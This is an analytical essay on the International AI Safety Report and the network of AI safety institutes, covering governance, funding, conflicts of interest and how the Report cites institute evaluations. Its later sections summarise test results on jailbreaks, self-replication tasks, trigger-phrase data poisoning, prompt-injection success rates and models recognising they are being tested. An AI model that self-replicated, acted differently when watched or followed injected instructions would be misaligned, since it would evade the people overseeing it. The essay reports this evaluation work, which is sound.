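# The International AI Safety Report and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

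## What the Report and the Network are, and how both began

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who has won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") links government bodies that test advanced AI or study its safety. These bodies come from nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

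The Report and the Network both go back to the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) belongs to the Network, and some of its staff work in the Report's Secretariat, which provides operational support. UK AISI also tests AI models. How close the Report and the Network are matters because the Report's writers must weigh evidence independently, and some of the evidence on advanced AI comes from institutes like UK AISI.

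### Reviewing evidence and producing it

The Report is an evidence synthesis, so its writers weigh existing studies and run no tests of their own. This limit comes from the Report's mandate, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), under which the writers summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, "rather than producing new material". The web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (UK government, 2025), lists the three questions it covers: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks.

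An institute produces evidence of the kind that such a review draws on. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for the first British evaluations:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, for example in cybercrime or in biological and chemical science
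- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to privacy
- the strength of a system's safeguards, and how attackers might break them
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or replicating without permission

*Our First Year* (2024), by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, describes its testing methods. Staff ask a model hundreds of automated questions to gauge its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then probe the model in depth, a practice called red-teaming. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI system, and researchers measure whether the system improved their chances of success. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year.

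A test from that period shows how the two kinds of work differ. TIME reported in November 2024 that UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI) had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". That finding covers one model at one date, while a synthesis has to establish whether other studies of other models agree and how much confidence the whole set deserves.

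Institutes that test the same model can get different results simply because they set up their tests differently, so members use the Network to compare methods and agree on good practice.

The basic difference is that the institutes run tests and the Report's team does not, but their work overlaps in places. In its 2023 paper, the UK government also expected its institute to "assess and synthesise existing research" and to help build scientific consensus, which is close to what the Report does. The Report's writers also have a mandate to name research priorities, which the institutes could use in planning their own research.

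### Neither body regulates

The Report makes no policy recommendations. This rule was in the mandate of November 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restated it in the second full edition. They aim to give policymakers scientific information, and they leave policy choices to governments.

The British institute has similar limits. According to the UK government, it "is not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its evaluations are not pass-or-fail tests. Ilott and Leung also wrote that the results are not "government safety certificates". Others have hoped for something closer to a certificate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compared the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings. CSIS's *The AI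 Safety Institute International Network* (2024) suggested that AI companies might one day advertise that a model had passed an institute's tests.

The Network has no regulatory powers of its own, but one of its members, the EU AI Office, does regulatory work. The Office represents the European Union in the Network, and the EU's AI Act gives it the task of developing codes of practice for companies that build the most capable models. CSIS thought the Office might draw on the Network's work when it develops these codes. A method that the members agree on for scientific reasons could therefore still become part of the EU's rules.

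### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Two separate outcomes of the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 are relevant here, both from the second day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists them one after the other.

The European Union and the 29 countries attending, including China and India, agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio and promised to set up the Secretariat.

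A smaller group agreed on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session between ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China and India were not in this group. The governments planned to build their own capacity to test advanced models, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where they could do so safely. As its contribution, the UK launched the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, would become the institute and keep its chair, Ian Hogarth. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit.

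The review therefore had broader support from the start than testing, which was a project of mostly wealthy countries and the companies whose models those countries wanted to examine.

The UK linked the two almost at once. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which it presented to Parliament that November and updated in January 2024, the UK government wrote that the institute would house the Secretariat for the Report's Chair, and added that "we envisage that the Institute's cutting-edge research will also inform the Report". This is the earliest clear statement of a link, and it covers both shared staff and the supply of evidence, which still connect the two. However, this was one government's description of its own institute. The other countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to a British Secretariat, but the mandate does not mention an institute hosting it or institutes providing evidence.

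### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On 17 May, the UK had published the first version of the Report, an interim edition titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, the same eleven that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park. The Statement is the Network's founding document, and it also names the Report.

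In paragraph 2 the leaders commend the work of creating or expanding public institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", that support research, testing or guidance. In 2.1 they acknowledge the need for a reliable and reproducible body of evidence to inform policy. In 2.2 they affirm their intention to use and promote common scientific understanding "through assessments such as the International AI Safety Report", in order to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". Paragraphs 2.3 to 2.5 cover cooperation on technical methods, including the exchange or joint creation of evaluations. In paragraph 3 the leaders state their "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

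The leaders treat the Report as a guide for policy and the institutes as places for research and testing. They do not ask the institutes to supply evidence to the Report, or the Report's writers to set priorities for the institutes. The British paper of six months earlier was more explicit about how the two connect.

A larger group of ministers, from 27 countries and the European Union, signed a further statement on 22 May. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. The ministers, too, mention the institutes and the Report separately. They affirm the "unique role" of institutes in a paragraph on safety and note the interim Report much later, in the closing section on next steps.

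### San Francisco, November 2024

Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced the Network at the Seoul summit, and the members held their first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The United States took the first chair. The fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, names ten initial members:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
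- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The membership differs slightly from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but did not join, and Kenya joined without having signed. Not every member had a body called an AI safety institute. CSIS noted shortly before the meeting that France, for example, had only a new evaluation programme run jointly by two of its research institutions. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the same ten members.

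All ten Network members had also been among the thirty parties that backed the Report at Bletchley Park. The other twenty, including China, India, Germany and Brazil, support the review but have no institute in the Network. TIME called China's absence notable. When the Report relies on tests by the Network's institutes, it presents the work of a third of its original backers to all of them, and readers in the remaining countries have no institute of their own taking part in the members' discussions of methods.

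In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as "technical organisations" and chose four areas of work: research, common practice in testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They affirmed the Seoul Statement but did not mention the Report. Their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) does not mention it either, although it names several other texts and initiatives that it builds on, including the Bletchley Declaration and the work of the OECD.

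The omission may mean little, since the only edition so far was interim. But it fits the record from Seoul, which shows that the Network did not begin as a supplier to the Report or a user of it. The people who described the two as parts of one plan were again British. In *Our First Year*, published the week before the San Francisco meeting, Ilott and Leung presented the Report as "today's baseline" for understanding AI safety. They wrote that governments would next have to define the capabilities they did not want to see, and that the Network would help them track how close AI systems were to reaching those capabilities.

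### The editions of the Report

The Report has so far appeared in three main versions and two shorter supplements, which carry the name Key Updates.

| Edition | Published | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
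| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India |

The Key Updates were a response to the speed of the field. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that a single yearly report could no longer keep up. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, describes the November supplement as the second of two. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives the release date of the second full edition. No later edition or Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

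The Report's scope has narrowed. The first full edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. For the second, Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, though they kept chapters on the labour market and human autonomy. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and the strength of safeguards now take up more of the Report. UK AISI has concentrated its testing on these same subjects, so the narrower scope probably makes the institutes' results more relevant to the Report than they were in 2025.

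One reason for the change was to avoid duplicating the work of a newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so its work is easy to confuse with the Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first publication, released on 1 July 2026, which covers human rights, culture, education and the economy as well as security. That publication is a separate assessment under a UN mandate, not an edition of the Report.

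## Who runs, writes and advises on the Report

Nine members of UK AISI's staff appear in the list of contributors to the Report's 2026 edition. They are there as part of its Secretariat, and none of them is among the writers. The people who work on the Report have one of three roles, which are easy to confuse:

- operational support, which the Secretariat provides by organising the work and keeping it on schedule
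- authorship, which belongs to the Chair and the writers he appoints
- advice, which comes from the Expert Advisory Panel (experts whom governments and international organisations nominate), from senior researchers and from outside reviewers

### From commission to publication

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. Together with later British notices, it gives the following sequence:

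1. The UK government commissions the Report and appoints the Chair.
2. The Chair decides the scope and chooses the writers and senior advisers. The Secretariat handles recruitment and may advise him on whom to choose.
3. Countries and international organisations nominate their panel members, and the Secretariat convenes the panel.
4. The writers draft the text. The panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts, with the Chair presiding. The Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
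5. The Chair and Secretariat try to bring panel members to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides.
6. Panel members see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or appendix.

Ireland's nominee used this right in the interim edition, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

Bengio and colleagues say that subject experts read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The panel then read a consolidated draft, as did 24 Senior Advisers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

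The Chair alone decides the Report's scope, writers and content, down to the final wording. These powers set the limits of the Secretariat's role, since the procedures don't list what it may not do. Besides arranging meetings, the Secretariat advises the Chair "in all their duties" and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers, so its staff could influence the text without having any authority over it.

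It is unclear how much say other countries had in these rules. The UK government wrote in 2025 that the Chair and the panel had agreed them, but Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK had established them "unilaterally". Their paper came out of an expert workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. Both accounts could be true. The UK published the rules on 1 February 2024, the same day it announced the panel in the press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, so the panel may have approved rules that the UK had already written.

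The rules were also meant only for the interim and first full editions, with a review to follow before any further report. The UK government last updated its web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), in July 2025, and changed only the list of panel members. The 2026 edition probably followed the 2024 rules or something close to them.

### Staff, copyright and money

The Secretariat for the 2026 edition had fourteen named staff: the nine from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. At least one of the nine, Freya Hempleman, had a post specific to the Report. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor profile, *Freya Hempleman* (2025), gives her title as International Lead of the Report's Secretariat.

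The British state owns the copyright to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), marked "Crown owned 2026", under a licence that lets others reuse the text. The Report also has a series number, DSIT 2026/001, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that UK AISI belongs to. These details give the UK no power over the content, though they make the Report look like a British government publication. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The UK government wrote of the previous edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

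The UK funds people to produce the Report, as well as the Secretariat. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, UK AISI needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay these people, including "technical specialists to write content". It awarded Mila a £720,000 contract without a competition. The department's award notice gives the contract dates as 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. An earlier contract with Mila, for the first Report, was worth £200,000, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The notices do not show which writers received any of this money, and most of the writers list other employers.

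DSIT chose Mila, Bengio's organisation, mainly so that the writers would be accountable to him. This puts some distance between the writers and the department, and also means that the Chair's own institute receives the contract. The department prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, as British law requires. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a critical essay on Bengio's various positions, reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. The minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment exists.

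### Who has ties to the institutes

None of the 2026 edition's 33 writers or its Senior Advisers lists an AI safety institute as an affiliation. France is the least clear case, because its testing programme began as a joint project of two research institutions. One of the two Lead Writers, Carina Prunkl, and one Senior Adviser, Gaël Varoquaux, work at Inria, a French public research body. The contributor list does not connect either of them with the testing programme, but it would not show part-time or advisory work that any contributor did for an AI safety institute.

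The panel has a few closer ties to the Network. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 list of panel members, gives each nominee's post, and only one is in an institute. Juha Heikkilä, the European Union's nominee, was Adviser for Artificial Intelligence at the European AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network. He already held a post there when *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed the panel for the first full edition, and he is also an author of the 2026 edition.

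Two other nominees on the July 2025 list worked in ministries that contain an institute. Chris Johnson, the UK's nominee, was DSIT's Chief Scientific Adviser. Abby Warren, the United States' nominee, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, which includes US CAISI.

Other Network members chose people from elsewhere in government, science or business. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer. Singapore nominated Denise Wong of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Australia had no nominee in July 2025 and later chose Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

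The Chair, Bengio, has the most ties. UK AISI's website lists him as a member of its advisory board. According to Kahl, he also chairs the group that advises Canada's institute, and in July 2025 he joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for safety research that UK AISI runs. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy and supported 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. It covers staff costs and overheads and is not a payment to Bengio.

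A minister told the House of Lords that the fund's advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This is an important safeguard, but the minister did not answer a question about whether board members had declared interests or withdrawn from any discussions. Kahl adds that a board can shape a fund's priorities without choosing its grants. UK AISI published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, and it is not known whether the institute had consulted the members beforehand.

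While he was Chair, Bengio advised the institute that hosts the Secretariat, and his non-profit won money from one of the institute's programmes. Nothing suggests that this changed the Report, but his connection to the institute is closer than any known connection of the writers or panel members.

### Two memberships compared

Twenty-nine countries and three international organisations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Comparing them with the ten members NIST listed when the Network launched gives three groups.

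| Membership | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|
| Panel and Network | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Network only | United States |
| Panel only | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates; also the OECD and the UN |

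The nominees from outside the Network give the Report some protection against relying too heavily on the institutes' results. Experts from China, India or Brazil, whose countries have no institute in the Network to defend, could object. Their power is limited, though, because the panel gives technical feedback but does not approve the text.

The United States dropped out after July 2025, when the UK still listed Warren as the US nominee. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and US officials do not seem to have publicly explained the decision.

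They may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements, since the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But the US was still a member of the Network in July 2026, so it had not entirely given up international work on AI testing. The decision has little practical effect on the Report, though its political effect could be larger because the US is home to many of the companies whose models the Report discusses.

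### The case against a government host

Critics of the current arrangement can argue that the UK has an interest in what the Report finds and can influence its content, because it funds the Report and staffs its Secretariat. On this argument, the Report could lean towards British interests even if nobody intended it to.

The funding and staffing are a matter of record. Defenders can reply that somebody has to pay, that the participating countries agreed to a British Secretariat, and that the writers answer to Bengio rather than to a minister. This is a fair reply about the daily work. But the UK decides whether to offer a contract, and a British minister appoints the Chair directly and had to agree to extend his term for the 2026 edition.

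The UK's interest in the findings is harder to judge. UK AISI receives £66 million a year to study the risks of advanced AI, and a report that presents those risks as serious supports the case for that budget. The institute produces some of the test results that the Report cites, and it coordinates the Network, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its fourth progress report, in May 2024, UK AISI presented the interim edition as one of its own "products".

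But the UK government also wants economic growth from AI, so not all of its interests favour a gloomy assessment. Some findings in the 2026 edition are also awkward for an institute that tests models. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. An institute could use this finding to ask for more money, but it also weakens confidence in institutes' existing results.

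The claim that support gives influence over content is the weakest part of the argument, because the Chair has the final word and panel members can record their dissent. Governments also have less control over the Report than over the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. Still, these safeguards work better against open interference than against small choices, such as which writers to suggest or how to summarise the panel's comments. The procedures call for an open process but do not require the Secretariat to publish those comments or the edits that followed, so outsiders cannot check whether the Secretariat's work affected the text.

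There is no public evidence that UK AISI staff or British ministers changed a finding. Pouget and colleagues criticise how the UK set the rules but describe no such case, and they considered UK AISI's expertise "a significant boon" to the Report. Kahl presents his points as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The appearance of influence is still a problem, because a government that disliked the Report's conclusions could point to the British funding, the ministerial appointment and the LawZero grant, and the published record would not settle whether these had affected the findings.

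### The search for a permanent home

In a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government promised to provide the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It expected discussions in the UN, the Network and other forums to inform that decision.

Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts in August 2024, before the Network's first meeting. They asked whether each had the necessary skills and resources (competence), could avoid capture by any government or company (independence), could withstand political and commercial disputes (robustness), and could attract a broad range of countries (inclusiveness).

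| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They thought the Network was a logical successor because its institutes have technical staff and close contact with AI companies. Its small and friendly membership would make serious disputes less likely, which explains the "strong" rating for robustness, but it would also exclude China and most other countries. The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports, but its members are mostly wealthy countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings scientific organisations together, is less politically contentious but has less reliable funding.

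Moving the Report to the Network would end its dependence on a single government. It would also bring the Report closer to the bodies whose tests it reviews, which might make the independence problem worse.

The Secretariat does not seem to have found a new host by early December 2026. It was still in UK AISI when the second full edition came out in February, according to the Chair's office's PR Newswire release. The Mila contract and Bengio's last documented term as Chair both ended on 31 March 2026. Kahl, writing in November, had found no renewal, so it is unclear who would lead a third edition.

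### How the UN panel compares

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI runs a similar review without a single national host. According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members elected the two co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, on 3 March. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, is also the UN's nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, so he, like Bengio, has a role in both reviews.

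The argument about independence has continued despite this design. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had wanted the UN to provide only administrative support and had not wanted this one office to run the secretariat. Oweke adds that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The panel also had to write its own rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed ones.

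Disclosure has drawn the sharpest criticism. Members must declare their interests to the UN. Kahl considers the process a good example because officials assessed the declarations before nomination and arranged for members to step back from some matters where necessary. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the public cannot see individual declarations. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they ask for published declarations and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts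 of interest after an investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Report is similarly weak on disclosing interests. Its 2024 principles call for transparency about contributors' interests, yet the 2026 edition's table of contents lists no section for declarations. The contributor list gives Bengio's affiliation with LawZero, but the size of LawZero's grant from UK AISI's programme became public only through an answer in the House of Lords.

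## Institute test results as evidence in the Report

Judging by its citations, the Report relies very little on the Network's institutes. In the 2026 edition's chapters on capabilities and risks, institutes published about 1% of the works cited and AI companies about 20%. Most of the institute documents describe how to test AI systems rather than report results.

### How often the Report cites the institutes

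The 2026 edition has about 1,450 references, numbered in order of appearance. The count below includes only the first 873, which cover the chapters on capabilities and risks and the opening of the chapter on risk management. A document counts as an institute's if its entry names a Network institute, or if the department or agency that houses an institute published it for the institute. It counts as a company's if the Report marks it with an asterisk, which means that an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors.

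| Subject | References | From companies | From institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and capabilities | 281 | 92 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 28 | 3 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 74 | 13 | 0 |
| Reliability and loss of control | 152 | 18 | 5 |
| Other subjects | 280 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 873 | 175 | 9 |

Eight of the nine institute documents cited in these chapters come from UK AISI, and the ninth is a technical post from NIST, which houses US CAISI. The chapters cite no other Network member's institute. By comparison, OpenAI has 26 entries, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, has about 20.

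Both totals are probably too low. Some company work has no asterisk, including *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI published. A paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek has an asterisk in its preprint entry but not in its *Nature* entry. The institute column leaves out papers that institute staff wrote with outside researchers, because the entries do not give authors' employers. There seem to be about nine of these, and counting them would raise the institutes' share to roughly 2%. The rest of the risk management chapter may cite institutes more often, since it covers safeguards.

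Two of the joint papers connect UK AISI with the Report's writers. Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data. Vasilios Mavroudis, also in the writing group, worked with institute staff on a study of data poisoning. The contributor list does not show these links.

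Only two of UK AISI's eight documents mainly report test results. The others include its general approach to evaluations, a protocol for drawing out a model's full abilities, its research agenda, and a software toolkit for isolated testing of agents, which are AI systems that act with little human oversight. The institute therefore seems to influence the Report's discussion of testing more than its conclusions about particular risks.

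### What the cited tests found

UK AISI's *Advanced AI Evaluations at AISI: May Update* (2024), the broadest of the cited tests, covers five unnamed models. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several also solved hacking challenges designed for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short tasks as agents. Basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on all five.

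Outsiders cannot repeat these tests, because the institute kept the questions and the models' names private. Bengio and colleagues cite the document among works on cyberattacks, alongside other works on how to run evaluations. They probably cite it as an example of method, since its results were old by 2026.

*RepliBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers without permission. UK AISI's researchers divided this ability into 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Of the five models they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. With ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but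 were improving quickly.

Bengio and colleagues cite both the paper and the institute's web page about it, and reach a similar conclusion on loss of control. They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. The Report's cautious wording is consistent with the institute's main caveat, that success on separate tasks does not show that a system can combine them.

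The Report uses the data-poisoning study less carefully. Souly and colleagues, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models on data that included malicious documents and found that 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. The number needed was about the same for models ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

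The second Key Update reports the figure of 250 documents accurately. It also states in its highlights that such attacks take relatively few resources "regardless of model size". That goes further than the experiment, which tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and only trained them to produce gibberish. The leading models are much larger, and a more complex harmful behaviour might need more documents. The Update attributes the claim to "some research", but a policymaker who read only the highlights would not know about either limit.

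The same Key Update cites a public competition in prompt injection, an attack that uses specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Zou and colleagues, who included UK AISI staff, ran the competition with the company Gray Swan AI. The Key Update reports over 60,000 successful attacks but leaves out the number of attempts, about 1.8 million, so readers can't work out that only about 3% succeeded. The total is still worrying, since one success can be enough to cause harm.

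NIST's post shows how much such success rates depend on the attacker's skill. US testers began with an existing set of simulated tasks and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate in an evaluation may therefore mean only that the testers have not yet found a good attack.

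### Whether the host's own tests weaken the Report

UK AISI has a role in the Secretariat and an interest in the findings, so one could argue that the Report should not cite the institute's tests at all, or that each citation makes the Report less independent. How much this matters depends on how heavily a conclusion relies on those tests alone and whether outsiders can check them.

For most subjects, the Report appears to depend little on institute documents. Without all nine of them, it would still have hundreds of other sources on the same risks. In the part on biological and chemical weapons, none of the works it cites for the first time comes from an institute. The evidence there comes from academics, think tanks such as RAND, and companies' own safety tests.

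The part on cyberattacks also counts against the idea that the host supplies the Report's main evidence. The only test result on cyberattacks in the executive summary comes from a competition, in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The benchmarks (sets of test tasks) that the Report cites come largely from universities and companies. Mavroudis co-wrote one of them, *HonestCyberEval*. This citation shows that conflicts of interest are not limited to the institute, although it is normal for the writers of a review to cite their own research.

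Few groups have tested self-replication, so without RepliBench the Report would depend more on companies' own tests, such as Google DeepMind's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A company has a more direct interest in the results than the institute does, because a bad result could delay a product.

The strongest reason for the Report to use institute tests is that institutes have access most academics lack. They can sometimes examine a model before its release, as UK AISI and its US counterpart did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they may also see safeguards or internal information that companies do not publish. If the Report excluded their results, it could lose some of the only outside evidence on the newest models.

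Companies grant this access voluntarily, so an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them and may agree to keep some details private. This could make its published findings milder than they would otherwise be, whereas critics of the British host tend to worry about the opposite bias. Keeping details private also makes the tests harder to check.

Citing the host's tests therefore does not weaken the Report much at present. The larger problem is that readers cannot easily tell when the Report does this. Bengio and colleagues mark company sources with an asterisk so that readers can consider the companies' interests, but they do not mark work by UK AISI. The prompt-injection competition has an asterisk because company staff were among its authors, but the Key Update's text does not mention that institute staff also took part. A second symbol for institute work would easily fix this.

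### Counting the same result twice

A synthesis gains confidence when separate studies agree. This fails if two sources report the same test, because the second adds no new information.

The second Key Update contains a mild example. It first cites Zou and colleagues for the 60,000 successful attacks. It then states that success rates "as reported by AI developers" have been falling slightly, but that attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. However, the caption of the accompanying chart gives its source as Zou and colleagues, "cited in" a 2025 document by Anthropic. Someone who read only the main text could think that the developers had independently confirmed the competition's findings. This is not a serious error, because the two sentences use different statistics and the caption discloses the data's origin.

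An example with invented numbers shows how much double counting can matter. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model could give real help to a hacker. An institute tests the model and gets a positive result, which is four times as likely if the model can help as if it cannot. The odds are now 1 to 1, a 50% chance.

The developer then repeats the institute's result in its system card, the document that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety. The Report cites both the institute and the system card. If the policymaker counts these as two separate tests, they will raise the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%, when the evidence supports only 50%. If the original result was negative, the same mistake could make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

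The 2026 edition's reference list makes such mistakes easier because at least eight works appear in it twice, usually as a preprint and a journal article. *HonestCyberEval* and *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* have different titles but are two versions of one paper. These duplicates do no harm if the text treats each pair as a single study, but they make the number of references a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence. The writers could avoid the problem by tracing every result to the people who ran the test and citing later documents only for what they add.

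### The delay between testing and publication

An institute's test result can appear in the Report only after staff have finished the test and published the result, and the writers have had time to assess it and put drafts through review. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so by early December 2026 its newest evidence was about a year old.

Some of its evidence was much older, including UK AISI's May 2024 tests, which were more than 20 months old when the edition appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, task length would grow at least sixfold in 20 months. A May 2024 finding about what models could not do was therefore of little use for describing models in 2026.

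A new Key Update would have shortened this delay, but none seems to have followed the 2026 edition. UK AISI can publish faster on its own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, just too late for the 2026 edition to use. The Trends Report covers two years of the institute's own tests on more than 30 models. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about 10% in early 2024. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

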